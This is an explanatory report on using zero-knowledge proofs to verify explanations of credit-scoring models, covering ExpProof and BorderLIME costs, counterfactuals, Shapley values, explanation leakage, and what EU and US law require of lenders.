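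With several features, the distance between the coefficients and their true values is at most √(2nε)/λ, where λ is the smallest singular value of the sample matrix and is small when the samples lie close together. For 300 samples that vary by about 0.2 in each feature, λ is at most about 3.5, so a tolerance of 0.001 allows a shift of 0.2 or slightly more. That may be enough to swap two features with similar coefficients, so a bank could perhaps move postcode from fifth place to sixth. A tighter tolerance would reduce the problem, but the circuit would have to carry more digits.

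### Applicants far from the boundary

LIME is of little use to an applicant whom the model refuses by a wide margin. For example, a model might approve incomes of 30,000 or more, and the applicant might earn 10,000. If LIME samples incomes from 9,000 to 11,000, the model refuses every sample. A linear model that always predicts refusal then matches the model perfectly on those samples but doesn't explain why the applicant was refused.

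BorderLIME, a LIME variant by Yadav and colleagues, first looks for the place where the decision changes. It moves away from the applicant in small steps along each of several random directions until the decision changes or it reaches a maximum number of steps. It then runs LIME around the nearest point it found with the opposite decision. In the example, moving upwards in steps of 500, it would reach an approval after 40 steps and explain the model's behaviour there, where income clearly matters.

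The right step size depends on the model. Yadav and colleagues define an input's stability radius as the largest distance within which the decision stays the same in every direction. They use the smallest stability radius over all likely inputs as the step size. Longer steps might skip a narrow region of approvals. The bank could prove this smallest radius once, in advance, or at least commit to it.

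BorderLIME takes more computation because each step is another run of the model. To prove that it found the nearest change of decision along those directions, the bank must also prove the model's answer at every earlier step. The circuit cannot stop early, so it includes the maximum number of steps for every applicant. Yadav and colleagues started with five directions and 250 steps, which means up to 1,250 runs on top of the 300 samples. They later cut the number of directions where fewer were enough. An older method by Laugel and colleagues searches in rings around the input instead of along lines, and would have needed even more runs.

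### Results on small credit models

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three public datasets common in fairness research. Adult (14 features) covers people's incomes, while Credit (23 features) and German Credit (20 features) cover borrowers. They trained a neural network with two layers of 16 hidden units (roughly 700 parameters or fewer) and a random forest of five or six trees on each dataset. They explained 50 test inputs per setting, using 300 samples and the top five features for each, on a server with 64 processors and no GPU. Converting the networks to fixed-point numbers with four decimal places reduced their accuracy by about 1%.

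These are the average costs per explanation with Gaussian samples of equal weight:

| | LIME, network | BorderLIME, network | LIME, forest | BorderLIME, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving time | 1.17 min | 4.85 min | 2.02 min | 8.46 min |
| Verification time | 0.11 s | 0.30 s | 0.14 s | 0.44 s |
| Proof size | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB | 16.2 KB | 17.25 KB |

These requirements are trivial for an applicant and manageable for the bank. Explaining 1,000 decisions a day with LIME and the small network would take one such server 19.5 hours, and BorderLIME would need four servers. The requirements hardly varied between datasets.

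The forests took longer to prove than the networks, even though proving a decision tree's output is easy when the proof covers only the path the input follows. Yadav and colleagues used ezkl's general-purpose circuit for inference, which probably evaluates far more of each tree than that path. A circuit built for trees should be faster.

They also tested whether versions of LIME that take less computation to prove explain the model less faithfully. They measured faithfulness as the share of 1,000 nearby points on which the linear model and the real model gave the same decision. Uniform samples take less computation to prove than Gaussian ones because they don't need a table lookup, and weighting all samples equally avoids the exponential. For the neural networks, none of the four combinations of sampling and weighting was clearly more faithful than the others, though Gaussian samples did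 slightly better on the Credit dataset.

Equal weights made little difference because the samples were so close together. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per feature and the default bandwidth, a typical sample gets a weight of about 0.93, whatever the number of features. Yadav and colleagues recommend Gaussian samples with equal weights, the version in the table. This choice saves the bank only a modest amount of computing, since even the slowest combination took at most about 1.5 minutes for a network.

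BorderLIME was at least as faithful as LIME and sometimes more so. It depended more than LIME on Gaussian sampling, but on the Adult and German Credit datasets, uniform sampling did equally well with three times as many samples. Raising the number of samples from 300 to 5,000 made all versions more faithful, and BorderLIME was then consistently more faithful than LIME on the neural networks.

A high score on this measure of faithfulness is weak evidence that plain LIME's explanations are useful. If the model refuses all 1,000 nearby points, an explanation that always predicts a refusal scores 100%, even if the applicant learns little from it.

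### How the cost grows with the model

For small models, most of the proving time goes to steps other than running the model. Yadav and colleagues timed three parts of the proof separately for a network on the Credit dataset. With two layers, sampling took 24 seconds, checking the fit took 60 and the runs of the model took 42. These times add up to more than the time for a whole proof, perhaps because each part repeats some fixed work. With 40 layers, sampling and checking the fit took almost the same time as before, but the runs of the model took 319 seconds. Each extra layer of 16 units added about seven seconds.

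A layer that size has only 272 parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a network with a million of them would take more than seven hours per explanation. This estimate is probably too high for wide layers, because the number of rescalings and ReLUs grows with the number of neurons, not the number of weights. Even so, it is a good reason not to expect ExpProof in its present form to work for large models.

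Newer proof systems are much faster at proving inference, and ExpProof could use one of them in place of ezkl's circuit. Multiplying published proving times by 301 gives a rough idea of what an explanation would then take. The hardware differs from row to row, and the figures leave out sampling and the fit:

| Model | Published proving time | 301 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, 1,029 nodes | 250 s for 5,000 records | About 15 s |
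| VGG-16, 15 million parameters | 88.3 s per image | 7.4 hours |
| GPT-2, about 120 million (zkGPT) | Under 25 s | Up to 2.1 hours |
| Language model, 13 billion (zkLLM) | Under 15 min | Up to 3.1 days |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (FlashProve) | 223 s for 24 requests | 48 min |

For a language model, the samples would be copies of the prompt with some words missing, and the explanation would list the words that most influenced the answer. LIME already handles text this way.

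Memory is another obstacle to ExpProof's single circuit. Zhaohui Wang estimates that one run of the smallest GPT-2 needs more than a billion constraints in a single circuit, so 301 runs would need more than 300 billion. The bank would have to prove the runs separately and link the proofs with commitments that keep the samples and answers hidden.

Separate proofs shift some of the burden to the applicant. With FlashProve, 301 proofs would take up 5.7 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take about 85 minutes, longer than making them. The bank could use recursion to combine them into one short proof, but proving would then take longer.

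*Beyond Training* (2026), a September assessment of ways to govern AI systems while they run, concluded that zero-knowledge proofs of inference still took too much computation for production use with frontier models. That is still a fair description of proofs of explanations, even after FlashProve.

The bank could save time by using fewer samples. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear model, the random error in LIME's coefficients shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Using 75 samples instead of 300 would therefore cut the number of model runs by three-quarters but double the error. Using 5,000 would reduce the error to about a quarter but take 17 times as long to prove, or more than 20 minutes per explanation for the two-layer network.

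## Which explanations are worth proving?

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations produced after a decision are little use when the two sides have opposing interests. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan wants one the applicant cannot contest. Bordt and colleagues think the bank can usually find such an explanation, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision.

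Explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction by the same model. In a test of four methods, one gave a large share of the credit to the first feature, and another ranked the ninth feature highest. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ even for a person who got the same prediction from both. A bank with two equally accurate models can therefore pick the one with the more convenient explanations. Plausible explanations are also weak evidence that a model is any good. On a breast cancer dataset, the explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

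Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly.

### What ExpProof answers

Yadav and colleagues built ExpProof in response to this objection, and it partly succeeds. The bank can no longer swap models, make up coefficients or change LIME's settings from one applicant to the next. But the bank still chooses the model, the explanation method and the initial settings, and Yadav and colleagues assume that it trains the model and sets LIME's parameters honestly.

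Researchers have already built models that make biased decisions while their explanations look harmless, so Yadav and colleagues say that ExpProof needs to be accompanied by a proof of training. A proof of fairness would also help, because it measures the model's decisions. A model that refuses too many people from one group would fail the test even if its explanations looked harmless. Neither proof would stop the bank from choosing between two honestly trained, equally fair models based on which explanations it prefers.

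A proof also doesn't fix LIME's weaknesses. Two people with identical applications might get different top features, each with a valid proof, because LIME would use different samples for them. Even the best linear model could be a poor match for the model it is meant to explain.

### Why customers cannot check explanations by comparing them

Applicants could try to catch a dishonest bank without cryptography by pooling their decisions and explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much of this data they would need. The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule that should approximate the model within a region around the applicant. An auditor tests the rule by counting how often it differs from the model's decisions for other people in that region.

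Those other people can be hard to find. If a region contains one person in a million, the auditor needs about a million applicants to expect one other person from it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of applicants needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an example of how small the regions can get. The data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 23 features, that is one person in 31 billion. Real credit data are probably less extreme, and they accept that some explanations of data with few features can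 be audited this way. For harder cases, they conclude that the auditor needs more access to the model.

Committing to a model makes up for the shortage of neighbours, because the bank can run the committed model on artificial applicants and prove the answers, as ExpProof already does with its 300 samples. The circuit could draw 300 more and compute how often the linear model agrees with the bank's model. This would give an applicant a proved estimate of the explanation's faithfulness, accurate to about six percentage points, without using anyone else's records. ExpProof does not include this figure in its proofs, though Yadav and colleagues measured it in their experiments. Adding it would roughly double the number of model runs, and some artificial applicants would have combinations of features that no real person has.

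### What other methods cost and tell

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a zero-knowledge proof can convince people of a statement without helping them understand it. Anything the applicant learns must come from the explanation itself. The table compares several methods and, where the number of features matters, assumes a credit model with 23 features.

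| Method | What the recipient learns | Model runs to prove, besides the original decision |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A change that would reverse the decision | 1 |
| LIME | Which features matter most near this application | 300 in ExpProof |
| Exact Shapley values | Each feature's share of the difference from a reference applicant | About 8.4 million |
| Sampled Shapley values | An estimate of the same shares | Up to 24 per random ordering |
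| Activation map | Which parts of an image mattered | None, or at least one per channel |
| Training-data attribution | Which training examples mattered | Many retrainings |

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "we would have accepted you with an income of 32,000". To prove it, the bank runs the altered application through the same committed model and proves that the result is an approval. The applicant already has a proof of the refusal, so the bank needs to produce only one more proof.

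A proved counterfactual is exactly true of the committed model, with no sampling error or linear approximation. It may stop being true if the bank updates the model before the applicant returns with a higher income.

The bank can still choose which counterfactual to give. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in the German Credit dataset. A bank whose model relies on postcode could always offer a counterfactual about savings instead. The advice would be correct, but the applicant would not find out that the model uses their postcode.

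Requiring the nearest counterfactual would leave the bank less choice, though someone would have to decide how to measure distance, for example how many years of age count as much as 1,000 of income. Proving that a counterfactual is the nearest is also much harder than proving that one exists, which takes only a single approved application. The bank has to prove that the model refuses every closer application, and nobody knows a short proof of that for neural networks in general.

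Yadav and colleagues faced the same problem when they designed BorderLIME. They concluded that the bank would have to put a whole search into the circuit or settle for a probabilistic guarantee, and that both would take many proofs of inference. For example, if the model refuses 300 random applications that are closer to the applicant's own than the counterfactual is, the applicant can be 95% confident that the model would approve fewer than 1% of the closer ones, though it might still approve a few.

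The proof is easier in simple cases. If only income may change, in steps of 500, and the applicant earns 28,000, the bank has to prove only seven refusals between 28,000 and 32,000. If the model is a single decision tree with 256 leaves, the circuit can check the applicant's distance to every leaf that leads to approval.

It would probably be better to let the applicant choose the question. Someone who suspects that their postcode counted against them could ask what the model would have decided with a different one, and the bank could prove the answer with one model run. An approval would be strong evidence that postcode decided the case, but a refusal would be weaker evidence that it didn't matter, because other features might carry the same information. This would give applicants a limited version of the direct testing that Bordt and colleagues recommend for examiners. Most applicants would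 probably find a few proved answers to their own questions more useful than a proved list of LIME coefficients.

No zero-knowledge system designed specifically for counterfactuals seems to have been published, but a general compiler such as ezkl can already prove the extra model run. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) addresses a different privacy problem, letting an applicant find the closest counterfactual without showing the institution their application.

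### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's score. The calculation starts with the reference applicant and switches the features to the real applicant's values one at a time. A feature's share is the change in score when that feature is switched, averaged over every possible order.

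Suppose the model multiplies two features, *a* and *b*. The applicant has *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, which gives 8, and the reference applicant has 1 for both, which gives 1. Changing *a* from 1 to 4 adds 3 if *b* is still 1 and 6 if *b* is already 2, so the share of *a* is the average, 4.5. Changing *b* from 1 to 2 adds 1 or 4, so its share is 2.5. The shares add up to 7, the full difference between the two outputs.

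The result depends heavily on the reference. If the reference applicant had a = 4 and b = 1, a's share would be 0 and the whole attribution would go to b. Real systems average over many reference applicants, but a bank could still choose applicants that hide a feature's influence. The bank should therefore commit to the reference data in advance, and ideally a regulator should choose it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a checklist for reporting these choices. Its credit-model example specifies 1,000 reference records and includes a warning that the method understates the joint effect of income and debt-to-income ratio, which are correlated.

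With d features, there are 2^d combinations of switched and unswitched values. With 23 features, that means about 8.4 million model runs for a single reference applicant. At the speed ExpProof reached with its smallest network, proving those runs would take about two weeks.

The bank can instead prove an estimate based on a few random orders, using a random key that neither side controls, as in ExpProof. Twelve orders would need fewer than 300 runs. The proof would show that the bank computed the estimate correctly, but the estimate would still contain random error.

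Decision trees are an exception because an algorithm called TreeExplainer uses a tree's structure to compute exact Shapley values in polynomial time (*VeriX-Anon*, 2026). A bank that scores applicants with trees could prove these values without sampling, though the circuit would have to cover the whole tree, not just the applicant's path.

Shapley values show an applicant how their score differs from a reference group's, but not what change would get the loan approved. They also do not define a region where other applicants could test them, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's method of comparing explanations does not apply.

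### Activation maps

Networks that process images produce activation maps, which show where a learned pattern appears in the image. Each of a layer's channels produces one map. Class activation mapping adds these maps, weighted by importance, to make a heat map of the areas that influenced the result.

In the simplest version, the network averages each map and passes the averages to one final layer. That layer's weights serve as the importance weights, so the heat map needs only a few extra multiplications and adds almost no work to proving the prediction. Other networks need another way to measure importance. Many methods use gradients, which require much more computation to prove. Score-CAM avoids gradients by using each map as a mask over the image, rerunning the model and measuring how the score changes. Proving this for a VGG-16 layer with 512 channels would take more than 12 hours at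 zkCNN's speed.

*Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) uses ezkl and Halo2 to prove Score-CAM heat maps. In its design, landowners claim carbon credits by submitting satellite images, and a small network compares each image with an earlier one to check for vegetation loss. If a landowner disputes the result, a human jury can ask for a heat map and a proof.

They tested this on a laptop, with a network of only 463 parameters and three channels:

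| Step | Processor time |
|---|---|
| Proving the model runs | 168.57 s |
| Combining those proofs into one | 7,950.2 s |
| Proving the heat map | 41.89 s |
| Checking the combined proof | 0.44 s |
| Checking the heat map | 0.09 s |

Without being combined, the proofs would take about three and a half minutes of processor time. Combining them took more than two hours and needed a 35.44-gigabyte key. It reduced their size from 243 to 18 kilobytes, which saves money on a blockchain but would hardly matter to a juror with a laptop.

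Esposito and colleagues calculate that the combined proof is worth making only if there are about 2,250 jurors, since each could compute the heat map in four seconds. That comparison assumes the jurors have the model, because they can't compute the heat map themselves if the weights are secret.

The proofs show that the heat map follows from the activation maps, but not that those maps came from the committed model. The company running the model extracts the maps outside the proof and publishes a hash of them. The maps themselves are also public, and in this network they come from the only convolutional layer, so anyone with the image could probably use them to work out that layer's weights.

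### Attribution to training data

An applicant might also ask which past loans led the model to reject their application. The most direct way to find out is to retrain the model on many different subsets of the training data and see how its decision changes. One study trained three million small image classifiers to do this. Proving every retraining in zero knowledge would be infeasible.

Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, give a protocol that lets a verifier check influence scores with far fewer retrainings. The scores should predict how the model's output would change if it were trained on a different subset. Checking their average error is not enough, because a dishonest prover could halve every score, for example to pay data suppliers less, and the error might still look acceptable. The verifier has to know whether other scores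 would have done much better:

1. The verifier sends the prover a list of random subsets, each with a random seed for training.
2. The prover trains a model on each subset and returns all the models with its influence scores.
3. The verifier retrains a few models, chosen secretly, and rejects the scores if any of the results differ.
4. The verifier uses the prover's models to estimate the smallest error that any set of scores could have. It then trains a few more models to measure the error of the scores it received, and accepts them if the two errors are close.

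Like ExpProof's duality gap, this method compares an answer with the best possible one without finding the best one. For a tolerance of ε, ignoring constants, the verifier trains about 1/ε² models, however large the dataset is, and the prover trains about 1/ε³.

The tolerance is too coarse to protect individual contributors. Suppose there are 10,000 equally influential training examples, the model's output lies between −1 and 1, and each subset contains about half the data. No score can then be larger than 0.01. A tolerance of 0.01 would let a dishonest prover change one score by 0.1, ten times that maximum. Limiting the change to 0.001 would require a tolerance of one millionth, and the verifier would have to retrain the model about a trillion times.

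The protocol keeps nothing secret from the verifier, who needs the training data and receives the weights of every retrained model. It might therefore suit a regulator with full access but not a loan applicant.

*ZK-Value* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the data secret from outside verifiers. It avoids retraining by valuing each training example according to whether similar examples in a test set have the same label. Making a proof takes seconds to minutes, and checking it takes less than 4.6 seconds. The proof can show that a data marketplace divided a payment by the agreed formula. But the values describe a simple classifier based on similar examples, so they do not explain the deployed model's decisions.

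### What explanations give away

Each explanation reveals something about the model's weights, even if the zero-knowledge proof that accompanies it reveals nothing more. *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of how explanations help people copy models, cites earlier work showing that gradient-based explanations are enough to reconstruct a linear model exactly.

The toy credit scorer with weights 3 and 5 shows how much one counterfactual can reveal. Suppose it approves scores of 39 or more, and an applicant with features 4 and 2 scores 22. The nearest approved point, measured in a straight line, has features 5.5 and 4.5. The changes, 1.5 and 2.5, are in the same ratio as the weights, so the applicant can combine this ratio with the score of 22 to recover both weights, and then calculate the cut-off. Requiring the nearest counterfactual, rather than any valid one, makes the proof harder and exposes more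 of the model. Complex models take many more queries to copy.

Explanations can also compromise the privacy of people in the training data. According to *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026), Shokri, Strobel and Zick found that releasing explanations with predictions makes it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training set.

The bank can limit the number of queries per applicant or report fewer features. It could also add random noise to its explanations, but the proof would fail unless the circuit included the noise. The noise should come from a jointly chosen random key, since a bank that controlled the noise could use it to hide a feature.

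### Language models

Nobody seems to have published a proof of an explanation for a language model's output. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) divides existing zero-knowledge systems for AI into those that prove inference, those that prove training or fine-tuning, and those that prove some property of training, with no category for explanations.

A counterfactual would be the easiest explanation to start with. The bank could remove one sentence from the prompt and prove the model's new reply. For a short text, the proof would take FlashProve about a minute. Karchmer and colleagues say their protocol can also check how much a model's internal parts, such as its attention heads, contributed to an answer. The verifier would switch parts off instead of retraining the model, but would need the model's weights to do so.

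A bank could also ask a language model to give its reasons in the refusal letter. A proof of inference would show that the committed model wrote those reasons, but not that they were the reasons for its decision.

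## What does the law ask model owners to show?

Laws in the EU and the United States require banks that use credit models to provide documents, logs, test results and reasons for decisions, but none requires a zero-knowledge proof. Supervisors can see nearly everything in confidence, while a refused applicant gets an explanation and has little means of checking it.

### The EU AI Act's new dates

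The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used to assess a person's creditworthiness. Most of these duties fall on the provider, who develops the system, and fewer on the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system is both provider and deployer.

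The high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment according to National Law Review, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, banks therefore do not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for credit scorers.

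If a bank puts a scoring model into service before December 2027, the Act applies to it only if the bank later makes a significant change to its design. A bank that relies on this exemption may have to show that it still uses the old model. It could publish a commitment to the model before the deadline and later provide proofs that match it. A new commitment would not show that the design had changed, since retraining on recent data changes the weights but may leave the design the same.

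### What the provider must record

In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must state the system's purpose and version, describe the design choices, training data, human oversight and risk management, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Authorities can ask for this documentation, but applicants cannot.

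Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and the bank must keep these logs for at least six months. The Act does not list what a credit scorer's log entries must contain, so a bank could perhaps comply without recording enough to reproduce a particular decision.

*Article 15* requires the system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum, so a provider could prove that its committed model scores 91% on a committed test set, but someone would still have to decide whether 91% is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the rules on those two qualities.

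### Who may look inside the model

Before a high-risk system goes into service, the provider must assess whether it conforms to the Act. Article 43 lets providers of credit scorers do this without an outside body, although the Commission has the power to change that. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A commitment would reveal that a model had changed since the last assessment, but a person would have to judge whether the change was substantial.

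Any outside scrutiny comes later. *Article 74* makes the financial supervisor the enforcing authority for banks. The supervisor gets full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data sets where its work requires it. It can see the source code only if this is necessary to assess conformity and if tests and audits based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. The article doesn't mention weights, though the EU's general rules on product safety checks also let authorities demand technical information. Authorities that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the supervisor.

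*Article 78* obliges all of them to protect trade secrets, including source code.

Because testing comes before a request for source code, a bank might be able to offer a zero-knowledge proof as part of that testing. A supervisor satisfied by the testing would then have no grounds to request the code. But the bank could not use a proof to withhold training data from a supervisor who needed to see it.

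### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a high-risk system's output leads to a decision that significantly harms them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 has applied since August 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone it, but did postpone the section that defines which systems are high-risk, and exempts existing systems until their design changes significantly, so lawyers could argue over whether an applicant can use the Article 86 right yet. For now, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which takes precedence wherever it already gives the same right.

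Under the GDPR, people subject to a fully automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what that phrase means in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency resisted explaining the assessment in detail, citing trade secrets.

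The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, one of the easiest kinds to prove. Publishing the weights instead would reveal the secret and still fail the Court's test.

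The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body must weigh the two sides' interests case by case and decide how much the customer may see. A national law cannot replace this assessment with a general exclusion for trade secrets, as an Austrian provision did.

The Austrian court that referred the case had also asked whether the customer must be able to check that the decision was really based on the information disclosed. The Court of Justice did not require any technical means of checking this. A zero-knowledge proof could provide one. It might also affect the balance, because an authority has less reason to give the customer secret material just to check an explanation if the company can prove that the explanation came from the model it used. No court seems to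 have ruled on that argument.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to notify applicants of a refusal, generally within 30 days. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

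For scoring systems, the commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to report the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark.

The toy credit scorer, with weights 3 and 5 and a pass mark of 39, illustrates how little there is to prove. An applicant with features 4 and 2 gets 12 points for the first and 10 for the second. Suppose applicants who narrowly passed averaged 15 points for the first feature and 25 for the second. The applicant's shortfalls are 3 and 15, so the second feature is the main reason for the rejection. Once the bank has committed to the averages, the circuit needs only two subtractions and a comparison in addition to computing the score. The bank would have to prove the averages separately, but only once for each version of the model.

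LIME can give the wrong reason here. Because the toy model is linear, LIME reports coefficients of about 3 and 5 for everyone and always ranks the second feature first. An applicant with features 1 and 7 scores 38 and narrowly fails. This applicant is 12 points short on the first feature and 10 points above average on the second, so the first feature is the true reason. A bank could attach a valid proof to a LIME explanation and still give the applicant a legally wrong reason.

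Shapley values fit the rule better. For a model that simply adds up points, they exactly equal these shortfalls when the reference group is the applicants who narrowly passed. They also extend to other models, such as neural networks, though proving them then takes many more model runs. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar, and a lender with a complex model would itself have to show this similarity.

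### What happened to SR 11-7

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, a letter on model risk, and the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued a matching bulletin. The two agencies asked banks to check that a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use, compare its predictions with what happened, and have people independent of its developers validate it.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April 2026. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and lets them fit their practices to their size and risks. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits and jointly issued the guidance, said that it contains no "enforceable standards" and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, according to regreport.info's *Banking regulators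 revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

This guidance therefore sets no fixed requirement that developers could prove they meet. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) bases its proofs on the wording of the old letter and treats the letter as still in force. Most of its measurements would still be useful to a bank that wanted to follow the new guidance.

They also describe how supervision works without such proofs. Banks send examiners validation reports, test results and sometimes the model's weights and customer data. This manual process takes about three months, during which a model can drift substantially.

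### Which duties are computations

A bank can prove in zero knowledge that it has complied with a legal duty only to the extent that the duty can be written as a computation on committed data, and few duties can be written entirely that way.

| Group | Duty | What a proof could show | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Declared accuracy | The committed model's score on a fixed test set | Whether the test set is suitable |
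| Computation | Use of the approved model | That a decision came from the committed weights | Whether the approval was justified |
| Computation | US reasons for refusal, for a points-based scorer | The largest shortfalls | Little, once the comparison group is fixed |
| Partly | Robustness | Results under listed changes to the input | Which changes and attacks matter |
| Partly | Data quality | Counts of missing values or of people in each group | Whether the data suit the purpose |
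| Partly | Logging | That nobody has altered the entries | Whether the system logs the right events |
| Partly | Explanation of a decision | That the explanation follows from the model | Whether the applicant can understand and use it |
| Judgement | Risk management | Almost nothing | Whether the bank found the serious risks and dealt with them |
| Judgement | Human oversight | How often staff overrode the model | Whether they should have done so more often |
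| Judgement | Soundness of the design | Performance against a simpler model | Whether the method and its assumptions make sense |

Uddin and colleagues classify some duties differently. They treat soundness of design as a statistical control, which a bank could prove by comparing its model's performance with that of a benchmark model. But a badly designed model can still beat the benchmark, for instance by relying on postcode. They suggest a digital signature as evidence of independent validation, but this shows only that the validator approved the model, not how carefully they examined it.

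Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, expect software to take over all of this work eventually, because AI systems change faster than people can assess them. They are right about speed, since a bank that updates its model every week could rerun an accuracy proof each time, while a human review would already be out of date. But existing tools are far from replacing the reviewer. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, tested 12 automated checkers and found them useful only for early orientation. Most rely on the user's own description of the system, given in answers to a questionnaire.

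### Has any authority accepted a proof?

No regulator or standards body appears to have accepted a zero-knowledge proof as evidence that a machine-learning model complies with a legal duty. Uddin and colleagues tested their design on public mortgage data but do not report approval from any regulator. Marino and Lane still call it an open problem to verify facts about an AI system without direct access to it.

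Authorities have accepted zero-knowledge proofs for other purposes in an ISO/IEC standard and an EU law, neither of which covers claims about a model. The standard deals with using the proofs for privacy. The law, passed in 2024 and concerned with digital identity, encourages member states to build them into identity wallets, so that people can prove a fact such as their age without showing the rest of their details.

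The AI Act does not stop a bank from adding a proof to its technical documentation, next to the signed test reports. The proof would carry more legal weight if one of the EU's delayed technical standards recognised it, because a system that follows those standards is presumed to conform to the Act.

### If supervisors can already look, why prove anything?

An obvious objection to using zero-knowledge proofs for compliance is that the law already protects secrets by limiting who sees them. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how sensitive information goes to narrower audiences in confidence. A supervisor who has a bank's model weights and logs can rerun any decision in a fraction of a second, with far less computation than a proof requires, and can also ask questions that nobody thought to put in a circuit.

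This objection is largely right for supervisors. A proof could save them from handling secret files and let them check far more often, but it would not give them access to anything they could not get in other ways.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without insight into how an algorithm reached them. An applicant who doubts an explanation can complain to an authority, but this is slow, whereas they could check a proof the same day. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, which concerned a €10 phone contract, the Court of Justice alone took almost three years to answer the Austrian court's questions.

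Private auditors, researchers and journalists have no general right under the AI Act to inspect a high-risk model, so they see what the owner agrees to show. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the Act's transparency duties by calling basic features of a system proprietary.

Business customers are in a similar position. A bank that buys a scorer gets the accuracy figures in the instructions for use and has to trust the vendor's tests or run its own. If the vendor supplies only a component of the bank's system, the Act requires a written agreement on what information and technical access the bank will get. The bank could ask for proofs in that agreement without waiting for a regulator to approve them.

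## Which properties of a hidden model can an auditor have proved?

An auditor who cannot see a model's weights can still ask the owner to prove how accurate the model is, whether it approves men and women at similar rates, or what data the owner trained it on. Accuracy takes the least work to prove, because the owner only has to prove the model's outputs on a set of examples. Proving how the model was trained takes far more work. None of these proofs can show that the data supplied for them are correct.

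### Test scores

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) prove statements of this form:

*There are secret weights, matching this commitment, with which the model gets this score on these examples.*

The owner compiles the model with ezkl and makes one proof for each example. Every proof contains the same hash of the weights. To show 91% accuracy on 1,000 examples, the owner needs 1,000 proofs, 910 of them with correct outputs.

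The owner can publish all the proofs with their outputs, which lets anyone calculate other measures. An auditor might discover, for example, that a face classifier with high overall accuracy does much worse on women. But a competitor could use the outputs to train a copy. The owner can instead make a further proof that checks all the others and reveals only the final score. This takes more computation and prevents auditors from using the outputs to find weaknesses that the overall score conceals.

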